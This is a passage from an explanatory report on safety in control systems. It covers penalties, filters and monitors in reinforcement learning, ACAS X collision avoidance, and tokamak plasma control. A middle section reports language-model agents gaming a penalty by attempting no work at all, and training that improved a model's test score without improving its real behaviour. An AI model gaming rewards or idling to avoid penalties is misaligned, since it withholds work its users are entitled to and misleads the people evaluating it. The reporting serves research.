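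| Task | Penalty ÷ 10 | Standard penalty | Penalty × 10 | Lagrange multiplier | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 138 / 26% | 118 / 6% | 135 / 0% | 136 / 4% | 136 / 0% |
| CartPole, following a path | 139 / 56% | 136 / 1% | 135 / 0% | 137 / 10% | 136 / 0% |
| 2D drone, hovering | 218 / 0% | 215 / 0% | 121 / 0% | 218 / 0% | 218 / 0% |
| 2D drone, following a path | 217 / 0% | 209 / 0% | 116 / 1% | 217 / 1% | 214 / 0% |
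| 3D drone, hovering | 219 / 0% | 214 / 0% | 107 / 3% | 218 / 0% | 223 / 0% |
| 3D drone, following a path | 205 / 0% | 192 / 0% | 75 / 0% | 204 / 0% | 213 / 0% |

With a tenth of the standard penalty, the CartPole policies broke a limit in 26% and 56% of episodes. Ten times the standard penalty stopped the violations on CartPole but cut the drones' returns by 44% to 61%. With the same learning settings for all six tasks, the filter had no violations on any of them.

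A designer can choose a different penalty for each task. On CartPole, the largest penalty comes within a point of the filter's return, with no violations. On the drones, the smallest penalty also avoids violations and comes within eight points of the filter's return, and on one task it beats the filter. So the sweep is much stronger evidence that penalties need tuning than that tuned penalties perform badly.

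On the 3D drone, the filter earned higher returns but also allowed violations. Its barriers covered only altitude and, when hovering, rotation about the vertical axis, while the penalties covered every limit, including speed and tilt. The filtered drones broke some limit on 6.3% of steps when hovering and 12.6% when following a path, compared with none under the standard penalty. Kushwaha and Biron added a Lagrange multiplier to cover the remaining limits, which eliminated these violations but also the filter's advantage in return: the combination scored 219 and 204, against 218 and 204 for the multiplier alone. The combination still helped on CartPole, where it had no violations, compared with violations in 3.6% and 9.6% of episodes for the multiplier alone.

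A filter cannot compensate for insufficient thrust. The 3D drone's thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover. When Kushwaha and Biron made the drone 5% heavier without changing the filter, the drone broke the altitude limit in every episode, compared with 65% and 73% of episodes under the standard penalty. Giving the filter the simulator's physical model, still with the old mass, did not help.

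The filter also checks only one step ahead. In one navigation task, a robot had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall, and the filtered policy was unsafe in 26% of episodes. The policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier was unsafe in 16% and the one trained with a fixed penalty in 6%, though the fixed-penalty policy earned only about a seventh of the return.

### Tuning the filter instead of the penalty

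Engineers commonly set the margin ρ to cover 95% of the model's prediction errors in recorded data. But a policy in training starts taking actions that are rare in the recordings. On one drone task, the margin then covered as little as 3% of the errors. The recordings came from a policy that rarely departed from its usual responses, so the data did not separate the effect of each motor from the effect of the situation. One model of the 3D drone had the wrong sign for one motor's effect. With more random variation in the recorded actions, median coverage on the drone tasks rose to between 88% and 96%. Enlarging the margin without improving the model was a poor substitute, because the larger margins used up much of the thrust available for corrections.

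Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their method still requires tuning. Engineers choose barriers and margins for each task instead of a penalty weight. But the limit is explicit, and engineers can adjust the margin of a trained policy without retraining it.

Engineers can also test the result with the study's certification procedure. They freeze the policy and the margin, then run 300 fresh episodes. If no more than eight are unsafe, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is at most 5%. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed as they were and 114 passed with a filter added. The test requires no assumptions about the model, but it applies only to that frozen policy in the conditions tested, and a 5% risk per episode is far higher than one in a billion.

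The filter caused a training problem that a penalty solved. When a filter corrects many different actions to the same safe one, they all lead to the same result, so the algorithm cannot learn which was better. Four of ten CartPole runs stalled for this reason, with returns of 8 to 32 instead of about 136. All four recovered when Kushwaha and Biron added a small penalty for each correction, proportional to the square of its size.

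Their paper also replaces an earlier version that reported no violations on CartPole and 96.8% fewer on a drone task. An audit found that the benchmark software had silently started some drone episodes outside the angle limit, and that the path the drone had to follow exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps. They repeated every experiment and withdrew both claims.

### A monitor and a Lagrange multiplier

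In the experiments by Haroon and colleagues, the policy chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save computing and communication, but a pendulum or a drone may tip over in the meantime. The monitor checks each choice, and its backup always acts at the shortest interval. For comparison, they trained a policy without overrides, using a Lagrange multiplier to penalise choices that failed the same check.

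On a drone simulated in two dimensions, the Lagrangian policy had a hard-violation rate of 35.4% at its best saved version and 59% at the end of training. The monitored policy had no hard violations, because the monitor replaces any offending action before it reaches the motors. Across the pendulum, CartPole and this drone, the Lagrangian policies waited 21% to 52% less between updates than the monitored ones. Haroon and colleagues suggest that a policy can choose long waits when an override will correct its mistakes, whereas a penalty leads it to choose shorter waits as a precaution.

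The multiplier was also unreliable. On the pendulum, the violation rate at the end of training averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between training runs, so the same design could work well or fail badly depending on its random starting point.

The proof accompanying the claim of "none by construction" shows that, in a linear approximation of the system's physics, each backup action within the motors' range reduces an overall measure of how far the system is from balance. It does not show that the tilt stays below the threshold, so the claim is weaker than it seems. The experiment also does not compare an override with a penalty alone, because the monitored policy also lost 100 points whenever the backup stepped in and 1,000 if the episode ended in a violation.

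On a more realistic 3D drone, the proof did not apply at the chosen update interval. The monitored policy never needed its backup. The Lagrangian policy had no hard violations and waited slightly longer than the monitored policy, about 0.31 seconds against 0.30. For this drone, Haroon and colleagues had switched from a neural-network version of Q-learning to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for varying its actions. They credit this reward for variety with keeping the Lagrangian policy away from the limit. If they are right, some of the 35.4% was due to the learning algorithm rather than the penalty.

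### A filter that simulates its backup

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) combines a barrier filter with a backup policy. At each step, the filter simulates the backup taking over and restricts the next action so that the backup can still bring the system into a small safe region without breaking a limit on the way. A simple controller that has been proven safe then keeps the system there.

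Yun and colleagues trained the backup with reinforcement learning to reach the region as quickly as possible. The learned backup needs no separate proof, because the filter checks its simulated path every time. A better backup can recover from more situations, so the filter intervenes less. On the drone task, the learned backup recovered from 84% of the relevant situations, compared with 60% for a conventional one.

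In both test tasks, the target path went outside the safety limits. In the first, a vehicle earned reward for following a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side, although its lane allowed only 1.8. In the second, a drone had to fly a vertical loop that rose above a 3-metre ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
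|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Filter with learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty was nearly as safe as the filter, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres on the loop, but it roughly doubled the tracking error. The comparison includes only two penalty sizes, so a value in between might have done better.

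The filter also used the exact equations of the simulated vehicle and drone, an advantage that no real system has. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell to zero. Kushwaha and Biron's drone policies, which were trained with a penalty for each correction, were unsafe in at most 4% of episodes with the filter off.

### When a penalty gives the same result as a limit

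In theory, a penalty can do everything a limit does. *Viability of Future Actions* by Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) restates a result from earlier work by some of the same researchers. The penalised problem is to maximise

G − p × (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

where G is the total discounted reward, p is the penalty, and c is positive for a failure and zero otherwise. The constrained problem is to maximise G using only policies that never fail. Above some finite value of p, the two problems have the same solutions. A larger penalty changes nothing, because the best policy never pays it.

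This result holds only if the system can avoid failure with certainty from its starting state. Mobileye assumed that every way of driving carries some risk of a crash, so the result does not contradict its argument. The result also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

The necessary penalty can be large if failure comes long after the mistake. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 10 extra points and leads to an unavoidable crash 20 steps later. With γ = 0.9, the crash penalty is multiplied by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so it must exceed about 82 points to outweigh the shortcut. If the crash comes after 50 steps, it must exceed about 1,900. Designers can avoid this growth by applying the penalty as soon as a crash becomes unavoidable, but they then need a way to identify that point, much as a monitor needs a test for whether its backup can still recover.

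The result changes for algorithms such as SAC that use *entropy regularisation*, a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. A number α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(q/α)

where q is the action's estimated value, including future bonuses. This is never zero, so no finite penalty rules out an unsafe action completely. If a safe action is worth 0 and an unsafe one −10, the policy takes the unsafe one about once in 22,000 choices at α = 1, and 12% of the time at α = 5.

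Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty can still make the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer wants. They also proved that once the penalty exceeds some finite value, a policy that always takes the most probable action is completely safe. Developers often remove a policy's randomness this way before releasing it, so the weaker guarantee may be enough in practice.

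The randomness bonus can even help a policy stay away from danger. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff edge, so a policy that must not go over collects less of the bonus there and tends to keep its distance. In tests on a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood more random disturbance to their actions. But the hopping robot moved more slowly, and in some runs it learned to stand still. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, or the bonus will eventually outweigh it.

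Kushwaha and Biron's hovering 3D drone had no violations with the standard penalty, but had violations in 3% of episodes when the penalty was ten times as large. The theory does not explain this increase. Training is the more likely cause, since Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make training numerically unstable when a neural network estimates the values. A designer therefore cannot choose a very large penalty and rely on the theorem alone.

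### The inaction trap

Some policies avoid a penalty by doing nothing, like the parked car in Knox and colleagues' comparison. Li and Shi (2026) call this the *inaction trap* in *RLVP* and study it in language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. In one experiment, an agent had to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It received a penalty for each step the checker rejected and no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because it could avoid every penalty by attempting nothing.

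Li and Shi give four rules for designing a penalty:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can detect, such as deleting a database, and not a lack of progress. If unproductive steps cost points, taking no steps is the cheapest policy.
2. Keep a reward for completing the task as the main reason to act, and never train on the penalty alone.
3. Pair the penalty with a small reward for the correct alternative, such as checking a file before overwriting it.
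4. Make sure the agent tries the correct alternative early in training, with a few demonstrations if necessary, and choose a target that it cannot game. The agent's own language model is a poor judge of violations. When Li and Shi used it as one, it caught every violation but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time, and the agent learned nothing useful from it.

Following these rules, they trained an agent on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the agent types commands into a real computer system. The agent took 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on the outcome alone. It also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so it had not become passive. But it solved only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that usually succeed.

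The penalty also depended on rules written by people, which a program used to recognise each forbidden action from the command and the state of the system before the command ran. Engineers could have used the same program to block those commands, which would also have prevented the remaining 0.66 harmful actions per episode. Training is more useful for teaching the agent what to do instead.

### Corrections that carry over to new situations

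These experiments mostly tested policies on the kind of task they had trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) examined how far training carries over in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One test placed the model in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits, so the test alone would have made the correction look successful. Training the model on a different task, advising people on their own ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

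## Aircraft collision avoidance: from written rules to optimised costs

Large airliners carry a computer that detects nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) follows written rules to do this. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), uses a table of numbers that a computer calculated from a list of costs. The airliner version of ACAS X chooses from the same advisories as TCAS, and engineers have run both through the same simulated encounters. Few safety-critical controllers can be compared this directly.

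ACAS X has to improve on a system that already works well. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one per 650 million flight hours. TCAS, in wide use since the mid-1990s, contributed to this fall, as did better air traffic control, training and procedures.

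### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS estimates the time to closest approach, *tau*, by dividing the distance to the other aircraft, the *intruder*, by the closing speed. For two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, tau is 20 seconds. The estimate is misleading at low closing speeds. An intruder 1 nautical mile away and closing at 36 knots has a tau of 100 seconds, but a turn could bring it dangerously close much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau, which reaches zero when the intruder enters a safety buffer around the aircraft. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes this and the rules that follow. If modified tau is below a threshold and the vertical separation is too small, or soon will be, TCAS declares the intruder a threat.

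Next, TCAS chooses a direction. It projects the intruder's path as a straight line and calculates where its own aircraft would be after a climb or a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of g. TCAS prefers the direction that does not cross the intruder's altitude, if that gives enough separation. Otherwise it usually chooses the direction that gives more separation. Finally, it selects the mildest advisory in that direction that provides the required separation.

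Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same altitude, 25 seconds from closest approach, and the required separation is 400 feet. A climb and a descent would each give about 460 feet. TCAS breaks the tie by choosing the descent. A "do not climb" advisory would let the aircraft stay level, without the required separation, so TCAS tells the pilots to descend. TCAS repeats the calculation as the encounter develops and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory. If both aircraft have the system, the units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

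An engineer with the recorded data can follow each of these steps, but the rules work best when everyone behaves as expected. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Katz and colleagues name the logic's fixed assumptions as a factor. Pilots' procedures now give TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions.

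### Why the rules were hard to change

TCAS alerts too often. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) cites monitoring data in which more than 80% of American TCAS alerts came during normal operations. About half came from one practice, where an aircraft flying by sight passes 500 feet above or below one flying on instruments. TCAS always alerts when two such aircraft approach head-on in level flight.

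Engineers could lower the altitude threshold below 500 feet, but the same threshold applies to encounters in which the intruder is about to climb or descend. Changing it therefore means repeating the analysis for all those encounters. The most recent revision, version 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

The Lincoln Laboratory report describes how engineers tried to correct the rules that estimate when two aircraft could lose horizontal separation, and the change had unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic. The report also mentions rules whose original justification has been lost. This weakens one of the main arguments for explicit fixes, which is that anyone can read them. After several decades of amendments by different organisations, someone reading a rule may not know what it was for or what depends on it.

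### A price for each alert

Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers should specify how bad each outcome is and let a computer work out when to alert. Their main measure of a bad outcome is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in ten of these events are actual collisions.

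Castle's (2014) slides for the FAA, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, give illustrative costs of 1 for a near-collision, 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for reversing an advisory and 0.009 for strengthening one. They also include a reward of 0.0001 for being clear of conflict.

In a simplified version with only one chance to act, the expected cost of staying silent is the probability of a near-collision without an alert. The expected cost of alerting is the probability with an alert, plus 0.01. The system should therefore alert when

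P(near-collision without alert) − P(near-collision with alert) > 0.01

or, in other words, when the alert lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. Suppose an alert would lower it from 1.8% to 0.3%. Silence costs 0.018 and the alert costs 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013, so the system alerts.

If the designers double the alert cost to 0.02, the expected cost of alerting rises to 0.023 and the system stays silent. Over a thousand such encounters, pilots would get a thousand fewer alerts and have 15 more near-collisions. With the original alert cost, the designers accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near-collision, but with the doubled cost they accept only 50. Halving the cost of a near-collision would have had the same effect, because only the ratio of the two costs matters.

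The formula also produces behaviour that a person would probably not write into a rule. When a collision is too close for a climb or descent to prevent, an alert incurs a penalty and has no benefit. Katz and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives no advisory.

### Working backwards from the collision

In a real encounter the system can also wait and alert later. To account for this, the developers of ACAS X describe each encounter with five quantities: the vertical distance between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the advisory already in force. A probabilistic model then gives the probability of each possible next state. In this model the intruder accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot's response time varies instead of always being five seconds.

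The computer fills in the table by *dynamic programming*, working backward from the end of the encounter. At time zero, the cost of a state is 1 if the aircraft are too close and 0 if they are not. For each state one step earlier, the computer calculates the expected cost of each advisory by averaging over the possible next states, and records the lowest. It uses those results to do the same for the step before that, and so on back to the start.

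For example, in an invented two-step encounter, the intruder soon levels off by itself in 90% of cases and poses no danger. In the other 10% it keeps coming. An immediate alert reduces the overall chance of a near-collision to 0.1%, so its expected cost is 0.01 for the alert plus 0.001 for the remaining risk, or 0.011. If the system waits and the intruder keeps coming, the chance of a near-collision is 20% without an alert and 15% with a late one.

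The computer starts with the later decision. If the intruder keeps coming, a late alert costs 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16, which is less than the 0.20 cost of not alerting, so the value of that state is 0.16. If the intruder levels off, the value is 0. The expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016. This is more than the 0.011 cost of alerting now, so the system alerts at once.

With the alert cost doubled, alerting at once has an expected cost of 0.021. Waiting leads to a late alert in one encounter in ten, at a cost of 0.17, so its expected cost is 0.017 and the system waits. Over 1,000 such encounters, alerts fall from 1,000 to 100 and near-collisions rise from 1 to 15. Raising the alert cost has therefore changed when the system alerts, without anyone editing a rule about timing.

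Waiting is often right at the original cost too. If a late alert could reduce the chance of collision to 2%, the cost of waiting would be only 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. Katz and colleagues describe the same pattern in an optimal policy for two aircraft in level flight at nearly the same altitude. While the collision is still some way off, the policy delays alerting until it is clearer whether the intruder will end up above or below.

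The table holds the same kind of value as Q-learning's Q(s,a), but the computer calculates it from a model instead of estimating it by trial and error. A rare crash doesn't have to happen to be counted, because the calculation weights each outcome by its probability, even if that is one in a billion. This avoids the noise that makes large penalties hard to learn from, but the model's probabilities have to be right.

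The method also has to describe the world with only a few quantities, because its tables grow so quickly. Five are enough for a vertical encounter between two aircraft, but a busy road junction requires more.

### Using the table in flight

The finished table is a frozen policy. About once a second, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, looks up the cost of each advisory and chooses the cheapest. Since its sensors are imperfect, it looks up several possible states and weights the costs by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the intruder will pass above and a 30% chance that it will pass below. If a manoeuvre towards the intruder costs 0.2 and one away from it costs 0.011, then a climb costs

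0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.011 ≈ 0.143

and a descent costs 0.068, so the advisory is to descend. TCAS would use only its single best estimate of the intruder's position.

Some written rules remain. ACAS X adds further costs during the flight, for example to discourage a descent close to the ground. If the other aircraft has already announced its direction, a very large cost rules out any advisory that conflicts with it. When there are several intruders, ACAS X judges each advisory by its worst result against any one of them and picks the least bad. When two intruders are at equal distances on either side, it can therefore advise no manoeuvre, because a turn either way looks equally dangerous.

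### Nine rounds of tuning

The computer finds the best policy for the costs it is given, so the developers still had to work out the right costs. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round they generated a table, simulated it alongside TCAS, examined the results and changed the costs.

Researchers measured safety on millions of encounters generated by a statistical model, which was based on nine months of American radar data. To assess alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around 21 busy terminal areas. They also inspected hundreds of encounters individually.

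The first table was much safer than TCAS overall, but pilots would have found it intolerable because it reversed its advisories nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The optimiser had found a policy that suited the listed costs, which did not reflect how confusing a reversal is for a pilot.

| Problem in early tables | Change to the costs | Result after nine rounds, compared with TCAS |
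|---|---|---|
| Nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for any further one | About two-thirds fewer |
| More disruptive climbs and descents than TCAS | Higher cost for an alert, plus a new cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| 54% more advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | Costs that favour crossing only when the aircraft are converging fast vertically | 53% fewer |

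When the developers disliked an advisory in some encounter, they looked for the cause in the cost function, changed the function and let the computer recalculate every entry in the table. They never edited an entry directly. As with shared weights in a neural network, a new cost can also change the advisory in encounters that nobody was worried about, so they compared each table with TCAS on the whole set of measures. Unlike the other changes, the infinite cost for a repeated reversal acts as a hard limit.

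The standard measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for the ninth table, which is 59% lower. For every 10,000 near-collisions without a system, there would be about 360 with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X. TCAS would itself cause about 162 of the 360, and ACAS X about 81 of the 148, by moving aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

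Holland and colleagues report the fall in alerts as 59% in their abstract and summary table, but as 50% in the text. The breakdown by operator supports the higher figure: alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, and no average of those three numbers can be as low as 50%. ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest advisory predicted to be safe.

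The size of the improvement depends on which encounters the developers count. Castle's slides include military, formation and parallel-runway flights. On this wider set, the version from the 2013 flight test alerted 30% less often than TCAS, but two runs later the reduction was only 15%. Run 12 brought it to 33% using transponder signals, or 39% with satellite-based position reports from the other aircraft. Retuning can undo earlier gains, just as an explicit fix can.

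Tuning the costs was nevertheless much faster than revising the TCAS rules. According to the slides, generating a table took about five minutes and simulating it took 20, and analysts reviewed the results weekly. A fair comparison with the six years for version 7.1 would have to include validation and standardisation, which took far longer than tuning for ACAS X.

The safety gain is also smaller for the published standard than in the 2013 results. *ACAS X* (2025), an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, reports FAA studies in which the airliner version, ACAS Xa, was 20% safer than TCAS and alerted 65% less often. In a European study, the safety gain was 16% to 24% when both pilots followed their advisories and about 47% when one did not. A model that allows for unexpected behaviour should have its greatest advantage when a pilot does not follow an advisory, because the assumptions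 behind the TCAS rules then fail.

### Checking a table that nobody wrote

The 2010 Lincoln Laboratory report anticipated a certification problem if aircraft used the optimiser's output table directly, because an engineer might be unable to understand the logic by reading it. The safety community would then need confidence in the method that generated the table, as well as in the simulations and flight tests. Certification would change little if engineers used the optimiser only for ideas and wrote the rules themselves.

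A table has some advantages for verification and audit. Every manufacturer uses the same one, so nobody has to translate hundreds of rules into code. The same estimate of the aircraft's state always gives the same costs, and an investigator can look them up to see how close the decision was. Both TCAS and ACAS X also broadcast a record of each advisory, which regulators collect. But the investigator cannot look up why one cost is 0.016 and another 0.011, because those values result from the model, the cost function and an average over a great many possible futures.

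Most of the evidence for ACAS X comes from simulation. Because near-collisions are rare, testers simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then reweight the results to match how often such encounters really happen. Developers of self-driving cars can use the same method. It gives a failure rate if the encounter model is accurate, but it may not reveal the strangest failures.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for those failures with reinforcement learning. The algorithm controls the intruder and the other disturbances, and it earns reward for causing a near-collision in the most likely way. One way to score likelihood is to add the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. A failure that needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −3, so it earns more reward than one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which scores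 −5. Collision avoidance was one of the earliest uses of the technique, which testers have since applied to self-driving systems and language models. An unpredictable learned policy does no harm in this role, because engineers can check any failure it finds by replaying it.

Neither method can show that no failures remain. For that, researchers have used proofs about *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Suppose an intruder is flying level at the aircraft's own altitude, and the pilot responds to a climb advisory as TCAS assumes. Once the aircraft has reached 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, its gain in height after t seconds is about

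25 × (t − 6.55) feet

which reaches 100 feet at t = 10.55. A climb advisory issued at least 10.6 seconds before the closest approach therefore prevents a near-collision in every encounter of this kind, including those that no simulation has sampled. Researchers can then compare the table with the theorem and look for advisories that fall outside the proven region.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published a much more general proof of this type for ACAS X in 2015. They compared it with the version of the system then under development and found cases where the system's advisory conflicted with their safety theorem. An optimised table is only optimal on average, under its own model and costs, so it can contain advice that is unsafe under another reasonable set of assumptions. A proof also depends on its assumptions, and the simpler proof above fails if the pilot takes eight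 seconds to respond or the intruder also climbs.

Flight tests revealed other kinds of problems. The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters and found performance issues, and pilots objected to some of the alerts. After flying the system across the United States for another nine months, the developers changed the logic for its preliminary traffic alerts and adjusted the software that tracks other aircraft, since even a perfect table of costs would not prevent tracking errors.

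### Replacing the table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also issues advisories to turn left or right. Its horizontal table depends on the intruder's distance and direction, the angle between the two headings, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Bista's robot table had 320 million entries. At the same resolution, the ACAS Xu table would have 1.6 billion, because including the previous advisory multiplies the size by five.

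Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's costs. A network with seven inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs has only about 13,000 weights. It learns from a table that engineers have already optimised and tested, not from crashes.

The network only approximates the costs in the table. If the correct costs of two advisories are 0.011 and 0.016, an error of slightly more than 0.005 can reverse their order. Testing the network at every point in the table would not rule out such errors, because they could still occur between those points.

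A *neural-network verifier* checks a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks consist of units that output zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it. As long as no unit crosses its threshold, the whole network is a linear formula, and a linear formula reaches its lowest value at the edge of the range. Suppose x is the distance to an intruder below the aircraft, in hundreds of feet, and a toy network calculates how much more it costs to descend than to climb:

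D = 1 + x − 2 × max(0, x − 3)

The aircraft should climb, so D must be positive. D rises from 1 to 4 between x = 0 and x = 3, then falls to 3 at x = 4. Checking these two segments proves that the network selects climbing at every distance up to 400 feet. If the range extends to 800 feet, the verifier finds a counterexample at x = 8, where D = −1.

A network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of units above and below their thresholds. Practical verifiers calculate bounds that rule out most of these without checking each one. Katz and colleagues can check, for example, whether the collision avoidance networks' advisory is always upwards when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below. These networks became one of the first test cases for neural-network verification.

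This partly answers the objection that engineers cannot inspect a network for gaps. They can check whether a stated property holds throughout a region of inputs and get either a proof or a counterexample. But someone has to think of the property and write it down, and a proof about the network does not cover errors in the sensors or the model of the pilot. The networks are also small and have only a few inputs, unlike a network that drives a car from camera images.

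Researchers have also tried training collision avoidance policies directly with deep reinforcement learning, which would remove the need for the table. Katz and colleagues say these methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to produce safe logic.

### Approval and use

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and standards bodies published the specification for ACAS Xa in September 2018. The FAA's own equipment standard took effect in February 2020. In March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment, the version of TCAS that gives climb and descend advisories. But as of September 2023, nobody had applied for certification of ACAS Xa equipment, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023).

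One obstacle was that European rules required TCAS II until March 2025, so airlines could not use ACAS Xa there. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (European Commission, 2025) now allows either system, as do American rules. According to Suchy's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (2024), about 30,000 aircraft worldwide had this class of equipment in August 2024, including about 20,000 in the United States. Airlines that already comply with the law have little reason to replace working units.

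Pressure to do so has grown since January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and as a retrofit on existing ones that must carry TCAS. A bill in Congress would go less far, requiring the FAA to set up a committee to make recommendations on requiring ACAS Xa (House Armed Services Committee, *ALERT Act Section by Section*). In July 2026 the NTSB's chairwoman was still calling for action on its open recommendations (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

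Optimised costs alone might not have prevented the Washington collision. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended in the accident. Near the ground, TCAS withholds climb and descend advisories, and ACAS Xa withholds them below the same altitudes. This limit is a written rule that overrides the table, however high the cost assigned to a collision. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether it can safely lower those altitudes and, if so, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry the system.

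## Fusion plasma control by a trained policy

The developers of ACAS X could calculate a table because five quantities were enough to describe a vertical encounter between two aircraft. The magnetic controller of the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a fusion experiment in Lausanne, uses 92 sensor values. With 20 levels for each value, a table would need about 10¹²⁰ entries. For *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues instead trained a neural network in a simulator, then used it without further training to control the real machine. Their result is the strongest case on real hardware for learning from rewards and penalties, although engineers still had to find the causes of many errors themselves.

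### What the controller has to do

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from the nuclei. Physicists hope to generate power by fusing hydrogen nuclei in the plasma. TCV's vessel is 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. The controller sets the voltages on 19 coils ten thousand times a second to keep the plasma's position, shape and electric current on target. Each run, called a discharge, lasts one or two seconds.

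A vertically stretched plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it moves up slightly, the magnetic field pushes it up further. In the most stretched plasma that Degrave and colleagues tested, an uncorrected displacement would grow 2.7-fold about every 0.7 milliseconds, and the controller acts only seven times in that interval.

Losing control of the plasma can end in a *disruption*, a sudden collapse that puts heavy electromagnetic loads on the vessel. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent discharges on that Chinese machine disrupted, and that vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the identified causes. Research machines usually survive disruptions, but *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues,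 2024) states that even a few could irreversibly damage the plasma-facing components of ITER, the much larger tokamak that 35 nations are building.

Engineers conventionally build the controller from separate loops. They first calculate the coil currents that should produce the desired plasma, then add feedback to correct the errors. Most loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which sets its output u from the error e:

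u = K₁e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

The first term responds to the present error, the second removes small errors that persist, and the third damps fast movements. Engineers tune the three numbers, called gains, for vertical position, horizontal position and current, and must keep the loops from interfering with one another. Another loop controls the shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so a program reconstructs it from magnetic measurements during the discharge. Degrave and colleagues concede that these controllers are usually effective, but object that every new plasma shape demands a lot of expert work.

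### Rewards, limits and a frozen network

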